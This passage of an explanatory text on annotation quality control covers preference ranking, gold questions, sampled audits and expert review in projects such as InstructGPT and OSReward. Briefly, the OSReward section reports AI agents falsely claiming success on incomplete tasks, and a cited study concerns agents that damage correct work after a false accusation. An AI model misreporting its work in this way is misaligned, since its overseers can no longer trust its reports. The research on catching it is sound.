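Taking turns is a good way to get a complete description but a poor way to find mistakes in it, because the second person no longer works independently of the first. Annotators rarely corrected earlier descriptions. Shen and colleagues think this is probably because those descriptions were accurate, but someone who reads "six cars" before looking may also just accept the number.

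### Ranking several answers to one prompt

Preference comparisons allow a similar saving. For InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, annotators ranked four to nine answers to the same prompt (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 comparisons, one for each pair, so four answers give 6 comparisons and nine give 36. To make the 6 comparisons among four answers separately, annotators would have to read the prompt six times and an answer twelve times, instead of reading the prompt and each answer once.

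The comparisons taken from one ranking aren't independent. If an annotator ranks A above B and B above C, the ranking also puts A above C, whether or not she would have chosen A if shown only those two. There are 24 ways to rank four answers, so a ranking carries at most log₂ 24 ≈ 4.6 bits of information, while six separate choices could carry 6. For nine answers, the figures are 18.5 and 36 bits. Misreading one answer can also spoil every comparison that includes it, which is 3 of the 6 comparisons for four answers and 8 of the 36 for nine.

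This caused trouble in training. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the comparisons together as if they were separate, the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data, meaning that it fitted the particular answers in the dataset and predicted choices about new ones less well. They solved this by keeping all the comparisons for a prompt together in one training step and averaging over them:

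loss for one prompt = −[2 / (K(K − 1))] × Σ log P(annotator prefers the higher-ranked answer),

where the sum covers every pair and P is the Bradley–Terry probability. The averaging gives a prompt with nine answers no more weight than a prompt with four. It also saves computation, because the reward model scores each answer once per step instead of once for every comparison.

### Collection rounds

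Giving one person a batch of related items saves reading time. People also use "batch" to mean a collection round, which is all the feedback that arrives between one retraining of the model and the next. Collecting in rounds keeps the feedback relevant to what the model currently produces.

Suppose annotators compare answers of 50 to 200 words and usually prefer the longer one. The reward model gives longer answers higher scores, and training against those scores produces a model that writes 800 words. No annotator has compared an 800-word answer with a 300-word one, so the reward model is extrapolating, and more training against its scores makes its error more harmful. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) cites research showing that optimising against an imperfect reward model can make the true quality of answers worse. A new round in which people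 judge the 800-word answers would help much more than another ten thousand comparisons of short ones.

Ouyang and colleagues describe this as a repeatable cycle in which developers collect comparisons of the current best model's outputs, train a new reward model on them, and use it to train the next model. In practice, most of their comparisons came from models trained only on demonstrations. Bai and colleagues, who ran Anthropic's 2022 project, updated their models roughly every week.

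Rounds stretch a project over weeks or months, and annotators' standards may drift in that time. Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, had three students label the sentiment of tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa, in seven batches of 500. The students' agreement fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last, measured with a version of kappa that assumes every label is equally likely by chance. They also became more likely to give the same label several times in a row, which looks like fatigue.

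However, the best predictor of agreement was how close together in time the three students labelled a tweet. Kappa was 0.98 when all three labelled it within a minute and 0.65 when they were more than a day apart. The time gaps grew as exams and deadlines approached, so the effects of fatigue, pressure from other work and shifting standards are hard to separate. A kappa of 0.98 is also surprisingly high for sentiment. Perhaps the students discussed their labels, although they couldn't see each other's in the software.

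### Fatigue and order effects

Shen and colleagues measured the speed of untrained annotators over four ten-minute periods and recorded 0.14, 0.46, 0.40 and 0.25 details per second. The annotators started slowly because they were learning the task, which every new recruit has to do again. They may have slowed down at the end because they were tired, although each period covered only four to nine images.

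Tong, Chen and colleagues (2018) varied the batch size in *SLADE*. Crowdworkers judged whether each picture contained more dots than a sample picture with 200. As batches grew from 2 pictures to 30, accuracy fell from 98.1% to 78.3% and the cost per picture fell from 2.5 cents to 0.3 cents. Most of that saving came from lower pay rather than less work, because the pictures had little set-up to share. Workers earned 5 cents for a batch of 2 and 10 cents for a batch of 30, so the lower pay per picture may explain some of the drop in accuracy.

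The value of the cheap judgements depends on how the developer combines them. Seven votes from batches of 30 cost 2.3 cents, and even with independent errors their majority would be right only 95.6% of the time. One judgement from a batch of 2 costs about the same and is right 98.1% of the time. The cheap judgements can be the better choice if the developer is searching for something rare and counts it as found when anyone reports it. Three people who are each right 78.3% of the time would all miss it in only 1% of cases, at a cost of one cent. But if they are equally accurate when there is nothing to find, at least one of them will raise a false alarm 52% of the time. Counting any single report worked for the videos because workers ticked few activities that weren't there.

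An item's position in a batch can also affect its label. Beck (2025), in *Improving Annotation Quality*, reports that annotators became slightly less likely to call a statement hateful or offensive as they worked through a task. This may be a contrast effect, in which a rude message looks mild after twenty vicious ones. The order of questions about a single item matters too. In an experiment in *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023), annotators marked 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when that question came first, but 39.3% when it followed a question about offensive language.

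The usual remedy is to give each annotator the items in a different random order. Items that come late for one person then come early for another, so some of the distortion cancels out when the developer combines their labels. Shuffling can't correct a change that pushes everyone's judgements in the same direction. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest, as a hypothesis to test, that prolonged strain could have this effect on preference data, but most public evidence of strain comes from safety labelling and content moderation. The developer should keep each document's questions together, shuffling the order of the documents and the order of the questions within each one, because mixing questions from different documents would make the annotator reread each document.

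Sigurdsson and colleagues tested whether it helps to ask the same questions about every video in a task. With three questions per viewing, precision rose from 77.7% to 81.4% and the work went faster, but recall fell slightly. With 26 questions, recall fell from 62.0% to 55.2%. The researchers suspect that workers thought they remembered the list and stopped reading it. Requiring a yes or no to every question also lowered recall, from 63.3% to 55.7%, and made the work take longer.

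### When one item contains too much work

A single item can contain many small tasks, as when an annotator has to find every error in an answer and nobody knows beforehand how many there are. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help*, by Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues, describes a study of this problem in which crowdworkers drew a box around each face in 140 photographs containing between 1 and 14 faces. The score for a face was the area shared by the worker's box and the correct one, divided by the total area the two covered, and a missed face scored zero. As the number of faces rose, workers spent less time on each one, missed more of them and drew less accurate boxes.

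Pay was an obvious possible cause, because workers earned 16 cents per photograph whether it had one face or seven. The researchers tried two ways of paying per face, two ways of splitting the work into tasks of at most three faces, and a sequential method in which each worker added to the previous worker's boxes.

| Method | Average score | Seconds per task |
|---|---|---|
| Standard task | 73.7 | 183 |
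| Pay set in advance by number of faces | 69.1 | 227 |
| Low basic pay plus a bonus for each correct face | 59.5 | 243 |
| At most three faces per task, located by other workers | 71.7 | 614 |
| At most three faces per task, located from the answer key | 67.5 | 558 |
| Each worker adds to the previous one's boxes | 55.6 | 164 |
| Regular feedback on known items | 75.5 | 168 |
| Feedback with a running score, bonuses and blocking | 79.3 | 168 |

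None of the five changes to pay or workflow beat the standard task, and splitting the work took about three times as long. The sequential method did worst, although it resembles the method that worked for image descriptions. Hettiachchi and colleagues suggest that some workers mistook the task for a checking job and declared photographs finished too soon.

Only feedback helped. Immediately after completing some photographs with known answers, workers saw the correct boxes next to their own. When all the feedback came at the start, as a rehearsal, the average score was also about 75.5, but quality declined as workers completed more photographs. Quality held steady with regular feedback, so fatigue alone probably didn't cause the decline. The final version showed workers a running score and improved results most on the photographs with the most faces. It also blocked people who kept failing,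 so part of the gain may have come from removing poor workers.

### One misreading and many wrong labels

An annotator who confuses the buyer and the seller in a contract may get most of the ten questions about it wrong. This matters when a developer wants to know, for instance, how often a model answers questions about contracts correctly. If errors within a batch have correlation r, the formula for the effective number of votes applies here too, and b labels are worth b / (1 + (b − 1)r) independent ones. The time per independent label is then

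(s/b + m) × (1 + (b − 1)r).

With ten minutes of reading and one minute per question, this gives:

| Questions per reading | Minutes per label | Minutes per independent label, r = 0.1 | Minutes per independent label, r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| 5 | 3 | 4.2 | 6.6 |
| 10 | 2 | 3.8 | 7.4 |
| 20 | 1.5 | 4.4 | 10.1 |
| 50 | 1.2 | 7.1 | 18.8 |

The best batch size is √(s(1 − r) / (mr)), which is between nine and ten questions at r = 0.1 and about five at r = 0.3. Batches larger than this still reduce the time per label, but the developer learns less from each label and would do better to pay for another contract.

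Smaller batches also limit the damage one careless person can do. Pauli, Augenstein and Assent (2024), in *Measuring and Benchmarking Large Language Models' Capabilities to Generate Persuasive Language*, asked people which of two short texts was more persuasive, in batches of 90. They chose that size to avoid fatigue and to lose less money when they had to discard someone's work. Annotators began with four rehearsal examples, and each batch included attention checks. The researchers still had 15.9% of the annotations redone, and they didn't test other batch sizes.

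For long documents, a second reader can answer just a few of the questions. With the contract above, the first reader spends 20 minutes on ten questions, and a second reader who answers three of them adds 13 minutes. If the two disagree on most of those three, one of them has probably misread the contract, and the other seven answers need rechecking.

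## The case for testing annotators' work against checks

Supporters of checks argue that when testing a judgement costs less than making one, developers should spend money on tests rather than on more judgements of the same item. For example, a second reader can check an annotator's work on a contract by answering three of the ten questions about it.

Suppose a judgement takes ten minutes and annotators are right 80% of the time. If three people judge each item independently, each item takes 30 minutes of work and the majority is right 89.6% of the time. Now suppose one person judges each item and a reviewer spends two minutes testing the answer. If the reviewer catches three-quarters of the wrong answers and never rejects a right one, 15% of items go to a second annotator. Items then take 13.5 minutes on average, and 92% of the final labels are right. Even if the reviewer also rejects a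 tenth of the right answers, 90.4% of the final labels are right, at 14.3 minutes per item.

The saving depends on the test exposing the mistakes annotators make. If the same items mislead both the annotator and the reviewer, the test adds as little as an extra vote would.

### Testing the annotator

A developer pays for a screening test only once per person, so it adds little to the cost of each label. Candidates to annotate data for *Llama 2* (2023), a family of language models from Meta, took four tests. The first covered grammar, reading comprehension and writing style. In the second, they had to match the team's criteria on 80% of 42 questions and score four out of five for their own written answers. The third had 31 questions about the quality of answers, and candidates passed if they agreed with the team on more than 26. In the last test, they wrote responses to at least six prompts.

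Short tests misjudge many people. Someone who would agree with the team on 80% of all possible questions has about a 23% chance of passing the 31-question test, while someone who would agree on 90% has about a 19% chance of failing it. Screening also can't detect later problems, such as fatigue.

Screening also doesn't necessarily make annotators more consistent. Ouyang and colleagues found that OpenAI's screened annotators agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, compared with 77.3% for an unscreened group from the same suppliers. The screening may still have achieved its aim, which was to find people who were sensitive to different groups' preferences and good at spotting harmful outputs.

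Gold questions, items with known answers mixed into the work, catch people who pass the screening and then stop trying. Four are enough to catch most people who guess between two options, since a guesser gets all four right only 6% of the time. A developer needs about 130 to tell an annotator who is right 80% of the time from one who is right 90% of the time, with a 5% risk of error in each direction.

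An attention check is a question that anybody who reads it will get right. *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022) describes a project on offensive tweets that put five quality questions in every batch of 40. One specified the answer to give, two were repeats, and two were tweets that the researchers had already labelled as inoffensive or highly offensive. The researchers discarded any batch with two or more wrong answers to these questions, which removed 12% of the data. Repeats need no answer key, though an annotator may remember the first answer.

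Patterns in the answers can also reveal inattention. *Knowing What You Cannot Explain* (2025) excluded people who failed more than one attention check or gave every explanation the same score. These methods miss people who read carefully but misunderstand the task. They also miss people who paste the questions into a chatbot, because the chatbot will probably pass the checks.

Written justifications can expose misunderstandings. If an annotator prefers an answer "because it has more sources", a reviewer can see what criterion she is using and whether it is the right one. But in timings by He and colleagues, explaining a choice aloud took about five times as long as making it. At that rate, asking for a reason on a quarter of the choices would more than double the total time, although writing a sentence or two is probably quicker. A fluent reason may also be a rationalisation, or have been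 written by a chatbot.

### Testing the answer

The simplest way to test an answer is to ask a second person whether it is correct. This is quick, but the second person may accept a wrong answer that they would never have given themselves. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2023) describes an alternative called indirect validation. For example, one annotator is asked to write a sentence that contradicts a given sentence. A second annotator sees both sentences without the instruction and decides whether they agree, conflict or are unrelated. If the answer isn't "conflict", the item needs another look.

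Full verification can cost much more than a single judgement. For *QA-Align* (2021), workers matched questions and answers that expressed the same content in two different sentences. An item cost 30 cents when one worker did it, and 82 cents when two workers did it independently and a third arbitrated. The researchers used single judgements for training data and arbitrated ones for evaluation data, which makes sense because an error in the evaluation data distorts every later measurement.

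Program tests cost even less per answer. If an annotator writes a function that sorts dates, the developer can run it on dates whose correct order is known. Writing the tests may take an hour, but running them on another solution costs almost nothing, so the cost per answer falls as more solutions are tested, as it does with batching. The tests miss mistakes on inputs that nobody thought to include, and they don't detect code that works but is unreadable. They can also be wrong, as some tests in coding benchmarks have been.

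A reference answer works similarly for questions with a definite solution, such as a sum or a date. The developer compares only the final answer with the reference, and so misses faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right result. A strict comparison also rejects correct answers in a different form, such as "one half" instead of "0.5".

Programs can find suspicious labels even without a reference. Simple rules can flag combinations that should never occur, and a trained model can pick out labels that look wrong given the rest of the data. Klie and colleagues advise having people check the flagged labels, since automatic corrections can introduce new errors.

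### How many items to audit

In a sampled audit, someone reviews a random selection of a finished batch. If a share e of the labels are wrong and the auditor recognises every error, then

P(n checks find no errors) = (1 − e)ⁿ.

With 5% errors, the chance is 0.95²⁰ ≈ 36% for 20 checks and 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 5% for 59.

| Errors in the batch | Chance that 20 checks find none | Chance that 59 checks find none | Checks needed to reduce the chance to 5% |
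|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 82% | 55% | 299 |
| 2% | 67% | 30% | 149 |
| 5% | 36% | 5% | 59 |
| 10% | 12% | 0.2% | 29 |

The values in the last column are close to 3/e. The number of checks needed depends on the error rate the developer wants to rule out and hardly at all on batch size, provided the batch is much larger than the sample. Auditing a fixed percentage of each batch therefore checks too few items in small batches and too many in very large ones.

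Requiring a perfect sample also leads developers to reject many batches with few errors. A developer who accepts a batch only if 59 checks find no errors will reject 45% of the batches in which 1% of labels are wrong. Checking 185 labels and allowing up to four errors keeps both the chance of accepting a batch with 5% errors and the chance of rejecting one with 1% errors below 5%.

These figures hold only if the auditor catches every error. If the auditor notices only half of the errors, a batch with 5% errors passes 59 checks 22% of the time, and lowering that chance to 5% takes 119 checks.

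Spreading the sample evenly over annotators also helps. Suppose ten people each label 100 items, and one gets half wrong while the others make no mistakes, so 5% of the batch is wrong. An audit of six items per person has a 1.6% chance of missing the problem, compared with 4.6% for 60 random items from the whole batch. The developer also learns whose 100 labels to redo.

Measuring an error rate takes a larger sample than deciding whether to accept a batch. If an audit of 200 items finds 5% errors, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 8%. Klie and colleagues found that 200 was the median sample size among published datasets that reported an error rate, and that none of the papers gave a statistical reason for its sample size. They recommend at least 500 items, which would narrow the interval to about 3% to 7%.

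Auditing a larger sample does not help if the auditors accept wrong labels. The creators of TACRED, a dataset about relations between people and organisations, inspected 300 items and estimated that 6.7% were wrong. Other researchers later inspected the whole dataset and put the figure at 23.9%. Chance can hardly explain the gap, though Klie and colleagues present it as a lesson about sample size. At the later rate, 300 random items should contain about 72 errors, but the first audit found about 20. Unless the sample was unrepresentative, the first auditors must have accepted many labels that the later ones rejected.

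Repeated small audits can reveal errors that a single one would miss. For *Aegis2.0* (2025), a safety dataset for training models that filter harmful content, project leads re-evaluated 15 of every 100 items, two or three times a week. If 5% of a batch were wrong, a 15-item audit would find no errors 46% of the time, but the leads made at least 300 checks over 2,000 prompts. They sent annotators corrections with brief explanations and gave them at least a full working day between batches to correct their own work.

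### Quality control in two preference datasets

Preferences are hard to check when people are asked for their own opinions. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta collected the Community Alignment dataset in 2025. 3,603 people in five countries made 233,319 comparisons, choosing the best of four chatbot answers each time. Their instructions were to ignore what the company or anyone else might value, so the researchers could not mark a sincere choice as wrong.

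Instead, they tested annotators' attention. Each annotator began with ten training tasks, and 9.4% of these were attention tests in which only one answer was relevant. For example, if the prompt requested an essay for a school science project, one answer was an essay and the others were a recipe, a joke and a text about booking a cruise. The researchers removed anyone who failed two or more tests. They also organised annotators into queues of 500 people who shared a country and language, and kept each queue in training until its annotators had passed at least 85% of its attention tests.

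At that rate, ten tasks contain just under one attention test on average, so the rule about failing two can rarely have applied to someone who did only the required ten. The pass rate for a whole queue is much more informative, because about 470 tests per queue measure it to within three or four percentage points, which is enough to tell whether the instructions are working for that group.

During training, annotators also had to explain every choice. Auditors rated a random sample of these explanations, and a queue could move on only if at least 85% were medium or high quality. In the main phase, the researchers asked for explanations on 28% of annotations. They removed annotators who repeatedly gave poor explanations, copied and pasted them, or appeared to have used AI to write them. They removed more than 350 annotators over the whole project.

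Checking the reasons limited who could take part, because they had to be in English for the supplier's managers to audit them in every region. Annotators in Brazil, France, India and Italy therefore needed some English, and Zhang and colleagues warn that the data may not represent people who speak none. It also became harder to recruit people with less education. These limits are a serious drawback for a project meant to capture a wide range of preferences.

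An earlier project, *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), relied more on supervisors. Its annotators decided whether chatbot answers were safe and ranked pairs of answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. About 200 candidates took an entrance test, and the 70 who scored at least 90% against the researchers' answer key joined the project. Each finished batch went to the supplier's quality team and then to the researchers, who sampled at least 10% of it and accepted it if they agreed with at least 90% of the sampled labels. Two researchers had to approve any rejection.

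Suppose researchers sample 20 items from a batch of 200 and accept the batch if they disagree with at most two of the labels. A batch in which they would dispute 20% of the labels still passes about a fifth of the time. If they sample 100 items from a batch of 1,000, the chance is below 1%. The rule is therefore stricter for larger batches.

Dai and colleagues did not ask for complete agreement because it would have been unrealistic and too expensive, and risked introducing the researchers' own biases. Their 90% is already high for preference judgements. This may be because safety labels are easier to agree on than rankings, or because reviewers dispute a label less often when they have seen it first.

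### OpenAI's two summarisation projects

OpenAI had little control over its annotators' work for *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). Annotators working through Scale AI, a data supplier, chose the best of four summaries of a news article or Reddit post, and OpenAI trained a model on their choices while it was still collecting them. The annotators preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles.

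The model had mostly learned to copy, taking whole sentences from the original text 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% on news. The researchers suspected that annotators were mainly checking whether a summary copied the text, because copied sentences are usually accurate and easy to verify. On Reddit posts, annotators agreed with each other 46% of the time but with the researchers only 38% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. The gap could be noise, but a shortcut shared by the annotators would also produce it.

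Scale did use gold questions. A few trusted annotators labelled a large number of items, and the company kept those on which several of them agreed. It mixed these into the freelancers' work and removed people who did badly on them. If the trusted annotators also favoured copied sentences, these questions would have rewarded the habit that OpenAI needed to detect. The items also came from the original model, so they became easier to recognise as training changed the new summaries. Because training ran continuously, a poor annotator's labels might already have been used to train the reward model by the time anyone noticed.

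OpenAI changed the process for its next project, described in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020). The researchers first did many comparisons themselves and discussed their disagreements. They then hired annotators by the hour and gave them paid training. After some of their training answers, annotators immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Annotators stayed only if they were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough.

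The checks continued afterwards. Between 10% and 20% of each annotator's comparisons came from a shared pool, so the researchers could compare annotators with each other and show them where they disagreed. Annotators could ask questions in a chat room and sometimes discussed difficult items with the researchers by video call. Most batches also included the same kind of comparison, between an early model's summaries and human-written ones. A change in how often annotators preferred the model's summaries would have shown that their standards were drifting, but the rate stayed roughly constant.

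On one set of comparisons, annotators agreed with researchers 77% of the time, slightly more often than the researchers agreed with each other. The raw percentages from the 2019 and 2020 projects aren't comparable, because annotators chose from four summaries in 2019 and two in 2020. Correcting for chance agreement, as kappa does, gives a fairer comparison.

| Chance-corrected agreement | 2019, Reddit posts | 2020 |
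|---|---|---|
| Annotator with researcher | 0.17 | 0.54 |
| Researcher with researcher | 0.48 | 0.46 |

Annotators agreed with the researchers much more often than before. The researchers agreed with each other about as much as before, so the task had probably not become much easier. Closer supervision is the obvious explanation, but OpenAI also changed how it recruited and paid annotators, and the 2020 figure excludes comparisons in which either person had no preference.

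Stiennon and colleagues also compared their checks with redundancy. Taking the majority of three annotators raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%, but they usually collected a single label per comparison so that they could cover more comparisons. Using the checks to discard data didn't help. The reward model did no better when they left out labels from annotators who agreed less with the researchers, and it did worse without the low-confidence labels. A label that is right 65% of the time still carries some information. In this project, checks seem to have been more useful for teaching annotators than for filtering their work.

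### What published datasets use

Most academic projects use few of these checks, or at least report few. Klie and colleagues examined 591 papers that introduced text datasets, of which 314 involved human annotation or validation.

| Practice | Share of papers with human annotation |
|---|---|
| Measuring agreement between annotators | 52% |
| A separate validation step | 41% |
| Requiring a record of accepted work | 26% |
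| A pilot study | 22% |
| A qualification test | 18% |
| Training annotators | 18% |
| Estimating the error rate | 18% |
| Removing poor annotators | 13% |
| Automatic checks | 11% |
| Gold questions | 9% |
| Giving annotators feedback | 8% |

Measuring agreement was the most common practice, but it can't reveal a mistake that all the annotators make. More than half of the papers that reported agreement gave the number without interpreting it. Among projects that estimated their error rate, the median was 6%. Klie and colleagues rated quality management as excellent in about 25% of papers, sufficient in 45% and subpar in 30%.

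One researcher did all the coding for the survey and could count only what the papers mentioned, so actual practice may be better. But the sample favours popular datasets from leading conferences, which probably makes the field look more careful than it is. The sample also stops in 2022 and includes little from commercial suppliers. Klie and colleagues note that few studies have measured how much each practice improves the data, so using all of them doesn't necessarily produce better labels.

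### Gold questions and hard items

One objection to gold questions is that they come from items whose answers are already clear. *CrowdWorkSheets* used tweets that were expected to cause no disagreement, and Scale kept items on which trusted annotators agreed. Suppose four-fifths of a project's items are easy, and two annotators each get 95% of those right. On the hard items, one gets 80% right and the other 50%. If all the gold questions are easy, both annotators will score about 95% on them, although their overall accuracy is 92% and 86%.

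In *A Large-scale Dataset for Argument Quality Ranking* (2019), ten annotators rated each argument, and the researchers removed anyone who failed more than 20% of the test questions, typically 5% to 10% of people. They also recruited 600 people who had been reliable in earlier tasks. Even so, the average kappa between annotators on argument quality was only 0.12. Annotators who pass the test questions can still disagree on the ratings, either because the ratings are a matter of taste or because the question is unclear.

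Supporters can reply that an easy gold question only has to catch people who aren't doing the work. Failing one is strong evidence of carelessness, even if passing doesn't show that someone is careful, and careless work is common enough to justify the cost. This is a good defence of gold questions for routine quality control, but it gives no reason to trust the labels on hard items.

Harder gold questions would help more. A developer can plant a subtle error in a correct answer, so that the right verdict is certain but the error is hard to spot. Lù and colleagues did something similar when they paired recordings with instructions that the recordings didn't fulfil. But planted errors may differ from the ones models make, and someone has to invent new ones as models improve.

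Changing the question can also make hard items easier to check. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* suggests asking annotators to describe a problem with a summary instead of choosing the best summary. Two annotators may disagree about which problem matters most but still confirm that the other's is real. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) mentions a related proposal to give annotators several written rules and collect a separate preference for each rule.

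Another option is to take hard items from the real work and have qualified people decide the answers slowly. OpenAI's researchers agreed on only about 65% of the most difficult summary comparisons, but on about 95% of those they had discussed. An answer key for such items therefore takes far more work than one for easy items, though the developer can reuse it for every annotator. If careful people still disagree after a discussion, there is no correct answer, and testing annotators against the team's choice will select people who share the team's taste.

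## The case for slow review by experts

An answer key for hard items has to come from people who can work out the answers. Expert review helps because some outputs look right to everyone except a specialist who goes through them line by line. A calculation can reach the right total through two mistakes that cancel out, and a legal answer can rely on a case that a later ruling overturned. Quick votes rarely expose such faults because most voters don't know what to look for.

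Suppose an answer has a gap in its reasoning, and each crowdworker has a 10% chance of objecting to it. With five crowdworkers, a majority will object less than 1% of the time. The developer could instead reject an answer whenever anyone objects, which catches 41% of the flawed answers. But if crowdworkers also object to 10% of sound answers, that rule rejects 41% of those too, so the developer can't use the objections to distinguish flawed answers from sound ones.

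Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, argue that experts look at different features of an answer from everyone else. Given a medical answer, a novice might judge its tone or length. A clinician would check whether it treats an urgent problem as urgent, separates established treatments from contested ones and is only as confident as the evidence allows. (The lead researchers work at Forum AI, which builds evaluation systems from expert judgements, so they have a stake in the argument.)

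Some evidence suggests that such faults can be common. For *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad collected model answers to mathematics problems and college-level questions in 30 subjects, all with images. They kept answers that ended in the correct result and asked three experts to read the reasoning behind each one. The experts found flaws in the reasoning of about 40% of these answers, which a program that compared only the final result with a reference answer would have accepted.

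That figure is probably too high for current systems, because the answers came from models available in late 2024. The experts also had to count omissions as faults, so some of the rejected answers may have been incomplete rather than wrong.

Specialists may also be the only people with the vocabulary to describe what they see. *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (Cen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from crowdworkers' descriptions of short clips. One crowdworker described a dolly zoom, in which the camera moves while the lens zooms the opposite way, as a "weird warping effect". Another described an ordinary building as a circular tower because a fisheye lens had bent its straight lines. Other crowdworkers would probably have accepted both descriptions.

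### Judging separately before talking

Expert review usually combines independent labels with discussion, and the order matters. Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Thomson*, describe a process for the legal, tax and journalistic work on which Thomson Reuters, an information company, focused its AI model:

1. Write the guideline.
2. Have experts label a calibration batch with many borderline cases.
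3. Reconcile their differences in rounds.
4. Send any deadlock to a neutral expert responsible for quality checks.

Borderline cases show where the guideline is vague. If 5% of a project's items are borderline, a random batch of 50 will contain only two or three, too few to reveal much. Agreement on a batch chosen for its borderline cases will be lower than on ordinary work, so the developer shouldn't use it to predict the quality of the final labels.

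Finding a vague rule early saves work because the rule can cause the same dispute on every item it affects. In Yasunaga and colleagues' pilots, some annotators objected to details that they could not verify from the image, such as whether the liquid on a garage floor was water or oil. The researchers told them to focus on major errors and omissions, and explained what those were. The share of correctness judgements on which all three annotators agreed rose from 61% to 75%. At those rates, a thousand items would produce 250 disputes instead of 390.

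*FREA* (2026), a test of whether models can tell if a chemical reaction is feasible, used a similar process with two specialists, a pharmacy lecturer or professor and a postdoctoral chemist. To calibrate, they first labelled 50 proposed reactions, discussed their disagreements by cause and amended the guideline. They then labelled another 759 without seeing each other's labels, the source of a proposal or any model's prediction. The first specialist called 332 of these feasible and the second agreed on 255 of them, so calibration hadn't removed every difference between the two. The researchers left the calibration reactions out of their agreement figures because the specialists had settled those labels together.

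The experts should work separately at first so that their disagreements expose errors. Suppose two experts are each right on 90% of yes-or-no items and their errors are independent. They are both right on 81% of items, disagree on 18% and are both wrong on 1%. If the developer sends the 18% to a third expert who is also right 90% of the time, 97.2% of the final labels are right.

Now suppose the two experts discuss each item before labeling it, and the second always defers to the first. They agree on every item, but only 90% of the labels are right, and nobody knows which ones to recheck. Real experts would not defer every time, but each time one does, the developer may lose a sign that the label is wrong.

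A majority vote of three experts would also be right 97.2% of the time, but it takes three readings of every item instead of an average of 2.18. A third expert who reads the first two experts' reasons can probably also do better than another voter. The process still misses items on which the first two experts make the same mistake. If their errors have a correlation of 0.4, they are both wrong on 4.6% of items, and the final accuracy falls to 94.3%.

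Experts should discuss an item after labeling it independently, because one of them may have noticed something the others missed. An expert who found a false step can then point it out to two others who overlooked it, instead of being outvoted by them.

Researchers settle the remaining disputes in different ways. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026), a study of agents that damage correct work after a false accusation, requires two experts to quote the message or action that supports each label. A third expert then reads both explanations and the original material before deciding. Goldfarb and colleagues have a senior expert settle most disputes, but refer disagreements between reasonable people to a larger group, which takes a majority vote if it can't agree. The vote produces a usable label, but the developer would learn more about the item from a record of the split.

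Experts who have discussed many items may develop shared assumptions that they never write down. *ShiJianBench* (2026), a test of AI investment advisers, includes a check for this. Before experts settled their disagreements, its two main annotators reached weighted kappas of 0.75 and 0.71 on two scales. Weighted kappa measures agreement and treats small differences as less serious than large ones. Two people who had not helped to develop the guideline then labelled 30 conversations using only its final version. If newcomers disagree with the main annotators much more than the main annotators disagree with each other, the guideline is missing something.

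### Three readings and a meta-review

*OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) applied this approach to recordings of AI agents using websites, phones and desktop computers. The main difficulty was that an agent can announce success when it has left the task incomplete. The researchers later tested 27 AI models as judges, and accepting these false claims was the most common mistake for every model. A majority vote of the top three was only about a point more accurate than the best one alone, because the three tended to misjudge the same recordings.

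Six computer science graduate students did the first round of human labelling, after trying out the same applications. Three of them went through every screenshot, action and stated thought in each recording and wrote down the reasons for their verdicts. Under the researchers' rules, a correct answer counted as a failure if the agent had not found or confirmed it on the computer. If the three annotators disagreed, two experienced researchers examined the recording together in a "meta-review". They discussed the case instead of counting the annotators' votes, so one annotator's objection could prevail over two approvals.

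| Stage | Recordings |
|---|---|
| Labelled by three annotators | 1,128 |
| Unanimous verdict | 846 |
| Sent to meta-review | 282 |
| Discarded for quality problems | 109 |
| Kept in the full set | 1,019 |
| Re-examined as candidates for a hard subset | 373 |
| Kept in the hard subset | 284 |
| Verdicts corrected during re-examination | 18 |

The labelling, meta-review and re-examination took about 800 hours, or 43 minutes per recording. Three people read each recording in the first round, so each reading averaged at most 14 minutes. Having three people read everything therefore took the most time, and the senior researchers concentrated on the recordings where their time was most likely to matter.

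The 18 corrections are 4.8% of the recordings re-examined, and many of those had already been through a meta-review. A careful process still left some plain mistakes in the hardest cases. Unanimous verdicts got less scrutiny, because they were final unless the recording became a candidate for the hard subset. If all three annotators believed an agent's false claim of success, probably nobody checked the recording again.

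Annotators may also have agreed less than the reported figure suggests. Sun and colleagues report a "calibrated" alpha of 0.797, but any two annotators agreed 83.3% of the time. With the final set's mix of successes and failures, that rate gives an alpha of about 0.66 under the ordinary formula.

Disagreement among the annotators helped to identify difficult recordings. The hard subset came mostly from recordings they disagreed on, and the best model's accuracy, with successes and failures weighted equally, fell from 90.0% on the full set to 69.7% on that subset. Disagreement is a better guide to difficulty than length, but three people have to judge an item before the developer knows that it is hard.

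### Hiring experts and training them

Yasunaga and colleagues found their experts through Surge AI, a data supplier, and offered $250 an hour. If each judgement takes ten minutes, three judgements per answer would cost $125. Since the experts rejected 40% of the answers, each accepted answer would cost $208. The final dataset has 1,144 accepted answers, so the experts' time would have cost about $240,000 in total. For $125, the price of judging one answer, the organisers of the polyp study could have bought 12,500 judgements at a cent each.

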